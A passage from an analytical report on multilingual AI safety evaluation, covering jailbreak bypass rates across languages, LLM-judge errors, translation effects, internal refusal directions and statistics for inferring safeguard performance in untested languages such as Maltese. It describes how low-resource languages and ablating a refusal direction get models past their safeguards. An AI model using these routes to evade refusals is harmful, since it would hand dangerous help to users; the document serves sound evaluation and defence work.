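The ranking of these families is confounded with poor translation, which makes it difficult for a developer to argue that safeguards will hold in an untested language because they held in its relatives. Models tended to give more unsafe answers where the translation software tended to produce degenerate text. Models may have weak safeguards in Niger-Congo languages, or the requests may have been too garbled for the models (or the grader) to understand. Bad translation is less likely to explain the differences between models. All ten received the same translated requests, yet the pattern across families varied significantly from one model to another, and this variation remained under every control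 that Migone applied.

The bypass rates also do not support a ranking of the models. Migone calculated them in three ways, which condition on English differently but should all estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between methods, even though the answers were the same. A developer that quotes a bypass rate in a safety case should therefore explain how it selected the requests, and should not put much weight on having a better rate than a competitor.

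### Two models in ten languages

The joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute is much smaller, but native speakers read the answers, so it better shows what goes wrong. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij and colleagues report that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but they don't reveal which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none was more than about 10 to 15 points behind.

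The gaps depended on the type of harm. The models handled requests to violate intellectual property best and jailbreaks worst, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The two models differed most in Kiswahili, by up to 31 points in a category.

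In French, an overall score would hide large differences between types of prompt. Both models gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the ordinary harmful prompts, but on the jailbreaking prompts their scores ranged from above 90% for one technique to 20% for another. A developer that claims its safeguards "hold in French" would need to specify which types of prompt they hold against, and an inference from French to another language would have to be just as specific.

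The annotator found 21 cases out of 496 in which the English answer was acceptable but the Farsi one was not, and six in which neither was. Most of the 21 Farsi answers were safe in general but contained an unsafe detail. For example, when a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the model's English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and reporting the matter, but its Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour. A test that only counts refusals would have missed this problem, because the question did not call for a refusal. In the Cantonese comparison, by contrast, about as many cases failed only in Cantonese as failed only in English.

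These results come from two open-weight models, mostly with a single run per language, and Vij and colleagues call them indicative. The exercise's main purpose was to find out how well such tests work.

### When the judge is a language model

Human graders are slow and expensive, so most multilingual tests rely on an LLM judge. In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of grades in six of the ten languages:

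| Language | Grades on which the judge and the humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Japanese is one of the world's best-resourced languages, so a developer can't assume that a judge is reliable wherever there is plenty of text.

The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these, which made the models look safer than they were. Other errors were specific to a language. In Farsi, a model may explain itself before it declines, since a blunt refusal can seem impolite, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of an answer. In French, a model instructed to keep a password secret revealed it by telling the user that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge ruled that the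 model had kept the secret.

A judge that misses a larger share of harmful answers in one language than in another can hide a real difference in safety between them. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 English answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of them, while 60 of 1,000 Telugu answers are harmful and it catches 60%. It will flag 36 harmful answers in each language, and the developer could wrongly conclude that its safeguards work as well in Telugu as in English.

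If native speakers regrade a sample, the developer can correct for this. Let *r* be the share of all answers that the judge flags as harmful, *s* the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The true rate of harmful answers is then

(r − f) / (s − f)

In the Telugu example, with no false alarms, this gives 3.6% / 60% = 6%. The correction is least reliable where safeguards work well, because a small sample then contains too few harmful answers to estimate *s*.

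Lee and colleagues compared panels of three LLM judges with people on 97 tasks in English and Korean, measuring the correlation between the panels' risk scores and the human ones. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.90 for the original English prompts, but only 0.73 to 0.84 for prompts translated into Korean. When the translators had also adapted the scenario to Korea, it rose to between 0.87 and 0.95. The judges could evidently read Korean, but did worse on American scenarios translated into it. The sample is small, but it suggests that a judge's record in a language may not hold for every kind of test in that language, so validating it once is not enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating judges separately for each language and cultural context.

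### Translations that change the test

Most prompts in these tests were written in English and then translated, which can change how harmful a request is. If the request becomes vaguer or more innocent, the model may answer it helpfully without doing anything wrong. A judge that reads the translated request will probably pass the answer, but one that uses the English original may wrongly count it as a failure.

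*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which tests models that can use tools such as web search, checks whether translation preserved the harmful intent of its requests. A second language model read 296 translated requests in each of four lower-resource languages and judged the intent fully intact in 93.6% to 100% of them, depending on the language. In the worst language, about 19 requests failed this check and so no longer tested what they should. The paper also repeats its analysis in Igbo and Swahili with only the translations that passed three model-run checks. Closed models still called tools for harmful requests more often than in English, by 31 points in Igbo and 21 in Swahili, so faulty translation was not the main cause of the difference.

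A general score for translation quality does not replace a check that harmful prompts are still harmful after translation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used 199 harmful prompts that Claude Opus had translated into five Indian languages. An automatic tool rated the translations at 0.866 out of 1 on average, with little difference between languages. But the tool measures whether a translation is fluent and keeps the original meaning, not whether a harmful request is still harmful. Native speakers checked that in a small sample.

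Bad translation can also make a language look safer than it is. In the long conversations that Marx and Dunaiski ran, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the lowest rates of harmful answers but also more gibberish and irrelevant answers. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and then led the conversation, the harmful rate rose from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu. Much of this increase probably came from people adapting to what the model said, because human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where nothing needed translating. The data therefore don't fully support Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality decides whether these attacks succeed.

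A correctly translated prompt can still be a poor fit for local law or usage. One prompt in the joint exercise asked for help violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese graders worked from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so the request was legal. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although people may well write to a chatbot informally. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and argue that such benchmarks often miss culturally specific harm altogether.

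### Safe answers from models that did not understand

One prompt in the French part of the joint exercise told a model to avoid technical topics such as space travel, then asked it to decode a cipher about the first moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world. This answer was acceptable under the exercise's criteria, but only because of this mistake.

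The 2023 GPT-4 results show how much this can distort a comparison. Yong and colleagues graded every answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear. By the usual measure, GPT-4 was much safer in Hmong, with 29% harmful answers, than in Zulu, with 53%. But two thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear, and often GPT-4 had only identified the language or translated the request. Looking only at the answers that were clearly one thing or the other changes the order:

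| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of the clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

When GPT-4 understood a harmful request in Hmong well enough to respond clearly, it complied 86% of the time and refused only about one time in seven. The requests it understood may have differed from the rest, so this rate doesn't predict how often a model with better Hmong would comply. Still, improving GPT-4's Hmong could easily have made it more dangerous, even though its overall attack success rate of 29% suggested that its safeguards worked better in Hmong than in Zulu.

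To avoid this problem, *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports both the share of answers that are harmful and the share that are relevant to the request for each of 19 languages. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, 28% of answers were harmful and only 65% were relevant. For *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), people labelled six models' answers to 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin for comprehension as well as harm. Most models refused less and gave more harmful answers in the two African languages than in English. In Yoruba, whether a model engaged with a request depended more on whether it had understood the request than on its safety training.

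A model can refuse more often in a language because its skills in that language are weaker. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), two small models refused far more often in Bengali than in English when the harmful request was part of a long role-play. The refusal rate was 28 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 41 points higher for Qwen2.5 7B. When the models did answer, their answers were also less harmful outside English, with Llama's harmfulness score falling from 73 to 51 on a 100-point scale. The authors conclude that the models were worse at following the role-play, not better at recognizing harm.

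They also found a more mundane problem with their test, which stopped every answer after 768 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Text in other scripts needs more tokens than English for the same content, so the limit cut off more of the non-English answers. Cutting off an answer can only make it look safer, and some may have been cut off before the harmful part.

Answers that show a model didn't understand the request can support an inability case, but not a claim that the safeguard works. Developers can distinguish these answers from real refusals by grading comprehension separately and by sending harmless requests of similar difficulty. If a model can't explain in Maltese how to bake bread, its failure to explain how to make a bomb in that language is not evidence about its safeguards.

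### How many prompts and how many graders

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. There were no unsafe answers in English, five in Tagalog, and eight each in Swahili and Bengali. In total, 35 of the 375 answers in the five other languages (9.3%) were unsafe, so the difference from English is unlikely to be chance. The differences among the five could be chance, however, because there were only 75 requests per language. Eight unsafe answers out of 75 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%, and five with a rate from 3% to 15%.

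Chance alone can produce a ranking of languages. If a model had a true failure rate of 8% in each of 20 languages and a developer tested it with 75 requests in each, the lowest observed failure rate would typically be about 2% or 3% and the highest about 14%. The developer might then look for a linguistic explanation for differences that arose by chance.

Finding no failures is also limited evidence that a safeguard works. After *n* requests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 4% for the 75 English requests. To show with the same confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a thousand requests, a developer would need to test about 3,000 requests in each language without a failure, and even then the result would apply only to requests like those tested.

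The number of graders and testers also matters. In the experiments by Marx and Dunaiski, three native speakers tried to get harmful answers in isiZulu, and their success rates ranged from 29% to 79%. A developer that hired only the least successful tester would have thought its model far safer than a developer that hired only the most successful. In the joint exercise, one person evaluated the Farsi answers, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

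Qualified graders are scarce for the most dangerous subjects. Grading a Maltese answer about pathogens requires knowledge of both Maltese and microbiology, and the Frontier Model Forum stresses that fluency alone is not enough for such subjects. A fluent layperson may not be able to tell whether an answer includes the crucial step. Export controls can also restrict who may see the test material, and every additional translator, translation service or annotation platform is another place from which it could leak.

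A developer can divide the work between a Maltese speaker, who checks whether the model understood the request, and a microbiologist, who grades an English translation of the answer. This brings back the risk of translation errors, but the speaker can check the translation. The Forum suggests national AI safety institutes as partners, because they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. So far, there is the least evidence about the most serious hazards. The joint exercise covered crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks but had no category for biological or chemical weapons, and the Forum says public tests of those hazards are mostly in English.

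### A poor direct test or a good inference

With all these faults, a direct test in Maltese may not be better than an argument from Arabic or Italian. It depends first on what the test finds. The measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, on which 0 means worthless evidence and 1 conclusive evidence, makes this easier to see. Assume a cheap Maltese test with machine-translated prompts and an LLM judge that nobody has validated. If the safeguards work, the model passes 95% of the time. If they don't, it still passes 70% of the time, because the judge misses harmful answers and the model misunderstands some requests. (All the numbers here are invented.)

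| Evidence | What it supports | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the cheap Maltese test | The safeguards work | (0.95 − 0.70) / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.15 |
| The model fails the cheap Maltese test | The safeguards do not work | (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.71 |
| A good inference predicts a pass | The safeguards work | (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.90 + 0.40) = 0.38 |

The third row assumes a method of inference that predicts a pass 90% of the time when the safeguards work and 40% of the time when they don't. A predicted pass is better evidence of safety than a pass on the cheap test. But if the cheap test finds failures, the developer should believe the test over the inference, at least until a Maltese speaker has read the answers marked as harmful. There may be only a few, so this should take little time, and one confirmed harmful answer is enough to show that the safeguard can fail in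 Maltese.

A test with few prompts and good graders is imprecise, but its errors are as likely to make the model look dangerous as safe. The developer can calculate how large those errors might be and reduce them by adding prompts. If the judge cannot recognize harm in Maltese, however, adding prompts makes the result more precise without correcting it, so a wrong answer looks more convincing. With a limited budget, a developer would learn more from 200 requests written and graded by Maltese speakers than from 10,000 translated and graded by software.

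A good inference is also harder to make than the table suggests, because it depends on sound direct tests in other languages. If the judge accepts harmful answers in Arabic, Italian and French when they begin with a warning, an inference from those languages will repeat the mistake for Maltese. The developer also needs these tests to measure how often its method of inference is right, and has no basis for a figure like the 40% in the third row without them.

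## Whether one refusal mechanism serves all languages

If a model handled harmful requests the same way in every language, its developer would not have to choose between Arabic and Italian. One of the five warrants for Maltese is based on the assumption that it does, through a shared internal refusal mechanism. Researchers have begun to check this by looking inside models whose weights are public. Languages seem to share much of the mechanism, but requests in languages with little training text often fail to trigger it.

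### What a direction inside a model is

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. This list is the model's internal representation of the text up to that point. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so researchers treat each list as the coordinates of a point and look at which points lie close together.

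Suppose each list had only two numbers, and that harmless requests averaged (1, 2) and harmful ones (4, 6). The difference, (3, 4), is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one, which researchers call a direction. Each request is scored by how far along the arrow it lies, so the harmless average scores 2.2 and the harmful average 7.2. If the model refuses everything above 5, it answers a harmful Maltese request at (2, 3), which scores only 3.6.

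Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal representations. Models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found that refusal involves several directions, so the single-direction account is a simplification.

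### Evidence that languages share the mechanism

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Removing the refusal direction derived from English sharply reduced refusals in all of these languages, including those with other scripts. Directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with models complying with roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests after removal. The directions from different languages were also close to parallel.

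Yoruba was the exception. Without intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance to 28%, compared with zero in most other languages. The English direction therefore influenced refusals in Yoruba too, but the model was still unsafe in that language.

Some safety training in English also carries over to other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on 24,576 English examples to prefer a non-toxic continuation of a text to a toxic one. They gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

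They traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons, the individual units of a network. These neurons promoted toxic words in several languages at once, and English training made them less active in all of those languages. Manually reducing their activity cut the average toxicity score from 0.175 to 0.032.

This evidence supports the Maltese claim less than it appears to. The 17 languages were all high- or mid-resource, and the training taught models to avoid toxic wording, not to refuse requests. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little transfer for refusing malicious instructions. One plausible reason is that a model can avoid toxic words by suppressing them as it writes, but to refuse a request it must first recognize that the request is harmful, and a request for bomb-making instructions may contain no offensive words.

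Two later studies looked for shared parts of the network that matter for refusal itself. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified safety neurons that English shares with other languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced the connections between such neurons across layers, which they call safety pathways. Each language shared only a small fraction of its pathways with English, but languages that shared more tended to be safer. Disabling the shared pathways in Qwen3 8B raised its attack success rate on translated requests from 33% to 92%, while disabling the same number of random pathways had almost no effect.

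Such figures show only roughly how much each part contributes. In the same model, disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised the rate only to 83%.

Their most useful result for an untested language comes from an experiment in which they gave Gemma 2 9B safety training in several languages and then tested it in one they had left out. Across five such held-out languages, the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. It fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Training in other languages helped, but a developer would have had to test Bengali to learn that it gained much less than Korean.

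### Where the sharing breaks down

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language that Wang and colleagues studied, so it could have been a special case. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English. In the other languages she found:

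| Language | Complied normally | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

Removing the English direction raised the share of harmful Tajik requests that the model answered from 92.0% to 99.1%. The model had refused only 8% of these requests to begin with, so the removal eliminated almost nine tenths of its refusals, which indicates that they depended on the English direction. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model uses a shared refusal mechanism in Tajik, even though the model answers 92% of harmful requests in that language.

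Removing the Bashkir refusal direction, by contrast, barely affected English, where compliance rose from 4.9% to 5.9%, and it made the model refuse Bashkir requests more often. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safeguards are too faint or noisy to control refusal in any language. She also found that the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at a much later layer than the one she had used, so measuring at a single layer can miss a signal. Her results come from one model and machine-translated requests, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

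Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more negative conclusion. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful questions into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and also wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers computed the arrow from safe to harmful prompts in each language and measured how much of the English arrow it reproduced. A score of 100% would mean that it went just as far in the English direction, and a negative score that it pointed partly the opposite way. For the literal translations they found:

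| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The culturally adapted questions gave similar results. Swahili had by far the highest score in Llama but tied for the lowest in Mistral, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

These results are correlations, because Oppong and colleagues did not alter the models and measure the effect. Some models also split Amharic words into so many tokens that the measurements may be distorted. English was the only well-resourced language in the comparison. If French had been tested and had also scored 10%, the low scores would be weak evidence of a problem specific to low-resource languages.

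### Failing to recognize harm or failing to act on it

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it and still not refused. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. In English, the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests formed two clearly separate groups. In other languages the groups were closer together, and the harmful requests that the models answered lay between them.

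Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but often fail to act on it. They took a harmfulness direction from ten well-resourced languages and used it to score requests in 23 languages in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in the well-resourced languages and 44% in six low-resource ones. Yet in most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing would give 50%). Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

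This is compatible with the finding that African languages keep less than a tenth of the English signal, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 0.8 points above in Twi, which is 8% of the English gap. If scores within each group typically vary by 0.4 points, a random harmful request in Twi still outscores a harmless one 92% of the time. But a model that refuses only requests scoring more than 5 points above the harmless average would answer all the harmful requests in Twi.

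The negative scores are harder to explain. For Amharic in Llama, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones on average, while Aziz and colleagues found that they usually scored higher. The studies used different prompts and layers, and a direction computed from ten languages may carry over better than one computed from English alone. The prompts may matter most, because Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so their scores may partly reflect differences in style or subject.

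*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reduced this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and length. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, simple classifiers could still identify the harmful requests from the models' internal representations, even where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers. Both explanations may therefore be right, and models may recognize harmful requests in languages with a moderate amount of training text but do so less reliably in some of those with the least.

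A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides stronger evidence from Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. Its harm directions in English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel in the middle layers, with a cosine of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Strengthening this signal throughout the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. If the model had not distinguished the two kinds of request at all, strengthening the signal should have affected both about equally.

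They also found a possible reason recognition does not lead to refusal. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, called experts. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were. So the model may detect harm in much the same way in all six languages but rely on different parts of the network to produce the refusal. The overlap fell similarly in Qwen3-30B, an unrelated model.

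### What each explanation implies for Maltese

If models fail to refuse harmful requests because they do not recognize the harm, a model's general ability in Maltese helps predict how safe it is in that language. A developer would expect the safeguards to improve as the model learns more Maltese. Until then, its poor Maltese would also limit how much it could help an attacker.

If models recognize harm and still don't refuse, fluency in Maltese doesn't show that a model will refuse harmful requests in Maltese. The worst case is a model that writes the language well and complies with such requests. Oppong and colleagues describe an example in which Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. A developer that cited high scores on Maltese language benchmarks would only be showing that the model's harmful answers would be useful.

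This kind of failure should be easier to repair. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust the score above which a request counts as harmful, then strengthened the harm signal for those requests. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67% on average, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% were requests the adjusted classifier had missed. In Qwen, 68% were requests the classifier had caught but the model did not refuse, even with a stronger signal. The causes also varied by language. Most of Qwen's remaining failures in Burmese were missed requests, but in Amharic 77% were requests the classifier had caught. A developer that has diagnosed the failures in one low-resource language therefore can't assume that failures in another have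 the same cause.

Related languages also did not reliably behave alike. Aziz and colleagues adjusted the classifier with examples from one low-resource language and applied it to another. In Gemma, this worked about as well as using the second language's own examples, but in Llama it worked much worse. They saw no consistent pattern by language family or script, although six languages are too few to rule one out. So far, this research does not support the idea that Arabic examples would set the right threshold for Maltese.

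### What a shared mechanism is worth in a safety case

Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are universal applies only to safety-aligned languages, which they identified by measuring how often models refused harmful requests in each language. To know whether the finding covers Maltese, a developer would first have to measure refusals in Maltese, which is the direct test the finding was supposed to replace.

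A shared mechanism is also weak evidence that safeguards work, because it exists in languages where they fail. The English direction influenced refusals in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, and the models were unsafe in all three. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of finding a shared direction if its safeguards work in Maltese and a 90% chance if they don't (both numbers are invented). On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, finding one gives a support score of 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03, which is close to zero. Evidence that Maltese requests trigger the mechanism strongly enough to cause refusals would give much more support, but it requires measurements in Maltese.

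All of these results come from open-weight models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters and none with more than about 30 billion. The largest commercial models may work differently, since several recent ones showed almost no gap between high- and low-resource languages on MultiJail. A developer has its own model's weights, so it can test whether one refusal mechanism serves all languages. Outside reviewers usually don't have the weights, so they would have to trust the developer's measurements or ask for access.

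The evidence is more useful for challenging a safety claim than for supporting one. It gives a critic a specific reason to doubt that safeguards carry over to a language with little training text, even when the developer has shown that its model uses the same refusal mechanism in every language. It also weakens the argument that safeguards will work in Maltese because the model "understands" the language.

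### Measuring the mechanism instead of testing the safeguard

Unlike a behavioural test, an internal measurement doesn't require anyone to grade the model's answers. It relies on labels for the requests, which the developer already has. This avoids the errors of LLM judges and the need for graders with both subject and language expertise, such as a microbiologist who reads Maltese. The model also doesn't have to produce a harmful answer.

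Setting a threshold or finding a direction for a language still requires text in that language. Aziz and colleagues used 64 example requests per language to set their threshold, and Wang and colleagues used 256 to find a direction. For Maltese, a speaker of the language would have to write the requests or check the translations, because garbling alone may give a request a low harm score.

Li and colleagues tried a simpler measurement that needs no harmful requests. They took 200 toxic text openings available in all the languages and checked how often mGPT's internal representation of a non-English opening was closest to that of its English translation. Languages with more of these matches had larger drops in toxicity after English training, with a correlation of 0.73. The relationship is strong for such a simple measurement, but it leaves nearly half of the variation between languages unexplained,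 and the sample included no low-resource languages.

Other measurements can rank languages in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues scored how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separated inside Llama 3.1 8B, with higher scores meaning cleaner separation. Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. A developer that relied on this score would have judged Yoruba the safer language. As with measures of similarity between languages, developers should choose the method and layer in advance and check the scores against languages they have tested directly.

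Even a measurement that passes this check may save little work. Once the developer has 32 harmful requests in Maltese, it can send them to the model and have a Maltese speaker read the answers, which should take an afternoon. If the model complies with several, the developer knows the safeguard fails. If it refuses all 32, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate for such requests is below about 9%.

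The internal scores would then show how close the model came to answering, which the refusals alone don't show. If the Maltese requests scored barely high enough to trigger a refusal, slightly different wording might avoid one, and the developer would have good reason to pay for a larger test.

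## Predicting an untested language from tested ones

A developer that has not tested its safeguards in Maltese can still try to predict how well they work there from its tests in other languages. The prediction depends on premise 3 of the generalization argument, that the tested languages represent the untested one. The developer can treat the tested languages as a sample and calculate how many other languages the safeguards might fail in. It can also look for features of a language, such as its family, its script or the amount of text in it, that predict how well safeguards work.

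### What seven passes show

Seven languages are most informative if the developer picks them at random and every test gives the right verdict. Suppose all seven pass. If a share *p* of the world's languages would fail, the chance of picking seven that pass is (1 − p)^7. With *p* at 10%, this chance is 48%, so seven passes would be no surprise. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

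(1 − p)^7 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

Up to 35% of all languages could therefore still fail, or about 2,500 of the 7,164 in use. The limit falls slowly as the developer adds languages:

| Languages tested, all passing | Share of all languages that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The EU has only 24 official languages, so each test meaningfully reduces the share left untested. Suppose the developer picks seven of the 24 at random and all seven pass. If seven of the 24 would fail, the chance that all seven picked would pass is 5.6% (19,448 of 346,104 possible draws). If eight would fail, the chance is 3.3%. At 95% confidence, then, up to seven of the 17 untested languages could still fail. To be 95% sure that none of the 24 fails, the developer would have to test 23 of them.

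The developer in the Maltese example has tested at most six official EU languages, since Arabic is not one. Even if it had chosen those six at random, up to eight of the remaining 18 could fail.

These figures are limits, and the true number of failures may well be zero. But a developer that believes it is zero needs a reason other than the seven passes.

### How developers choose test languages

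Developers and researchers don't normally choose their test languages at random. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) examined test sets that their makers described as typologically diverse, meaning varied in grammar. It found that many resembled convenience samples, in which languages are chosen because data for them is available.

Convenience can distort the result enormously. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, used a task that exists in 1,506 languages, in which a model sorts Bible verses into six topics. They picked 20 languages in several ways and compared the average score with the average for all 1,506. For XLM-R Large, an older multilingual model, they found:

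| Languages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 20 that researchers use most often in "diverse" test sets | 59.7% |
| 20 picked at random (average of ten draws) | 12.4% |
| 20 picked to differ as much as possible in grammar | 5.9% |
| All 1,506 | 10.1% |

XLM-R got most verses right in the popular languages, but in the average language it did worse than guessing, which would get about 17% right. We can infer little about safeguards from the size of this gap, because XLM-R is far weaker than a current chatbot and sorting verses is a different task from refusing harmful requests. But the cause of the gap still applies, because models learn from the same plentiful text that makes a language convenient to test.

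The 35% limit holds only if the developer picks the tested languages at random. Suppose a model's safeguards work in the 100 languages with the most text and fail in all the others. A developer that picks languages by number of customers would see seven passes every time, although the safeguards fail in nearly 99% of languages. If it draws at random from a shorter list, such as the 30 languages for which it has graders, the limit applies only to those 30, which probably would not include Maltese.

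For the EU claim, the developer could draw languages at random from the 24 official ones, if it is willing to find graders for whichever are drawn. It could also deliberately choose languages that are likely to reveal problems. The method used for the third row of the table starts with the language whose grammar differs most from all others, then repeatedly adds the language with the greatest total distance from those already chosen. Ploeger and colleagues recommend this method for worst-case estimates. For safeguards, though, grammar may be the wrong difference to select on, since word order made no meaningful difference in the 79-language test.

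Language families are a rough guide even to grammar, though taking one language from each family is a common shortcut. In a database of 2,467 languages, Ploeger and colleagues found that a language's closest grammatical match belonged to a different family in 32% of cases.

### A limit for one language does not cover another

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, which showed only that its failure rate in English was below about 4%. If that limit had also held in the five other languages, the expected number of unsafe answers would have been at most 15 out of 375, and the actual 35 would have been extremely unlikely. Another thousand English requests would have tightened the limit for English without providing any information about Swahili.

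The test is small, and most of the difference between English and the other languages comes from one type of request. "Contextual" requests, which refer to an accompanying passage, made up a third of the test but drew 24 of the 35 unsafe answers. On the plain requests, the model gave 11 unsafe answers out of 250 in the other languages and none out of 50 in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test covers only one small model, and software did both the translation and the grading. The highest rate for contextual requests, 24% in Yoruba and Swahili, is based on six unsafe answers in each language, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* therefore presents the result as an existence proof that a model can pass in English and fail in other languages.

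Medical researchers face a similar problem when they predict a new patient's result from many measurements of a few patients. More measurements per patient help little if patients differ a lot. In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) worked out what predictions such data can support without assumptions about how the groups are distributed. Their central condition, exchangeability, here means that nothing known in advance sets the new language apart from the tested ones.

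Under that condition, the new language is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the languages by safety. With seven tested languages, it has a one in eight chance of being the least safe. With 19, the chance is one in 20, so 19 is the fewest tested languages for which the worst result can serve as a 95% limit for the next language. For a range with both an upper and a lower limit, Dunn and colleagues need at least 39 groups, which here are languages. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

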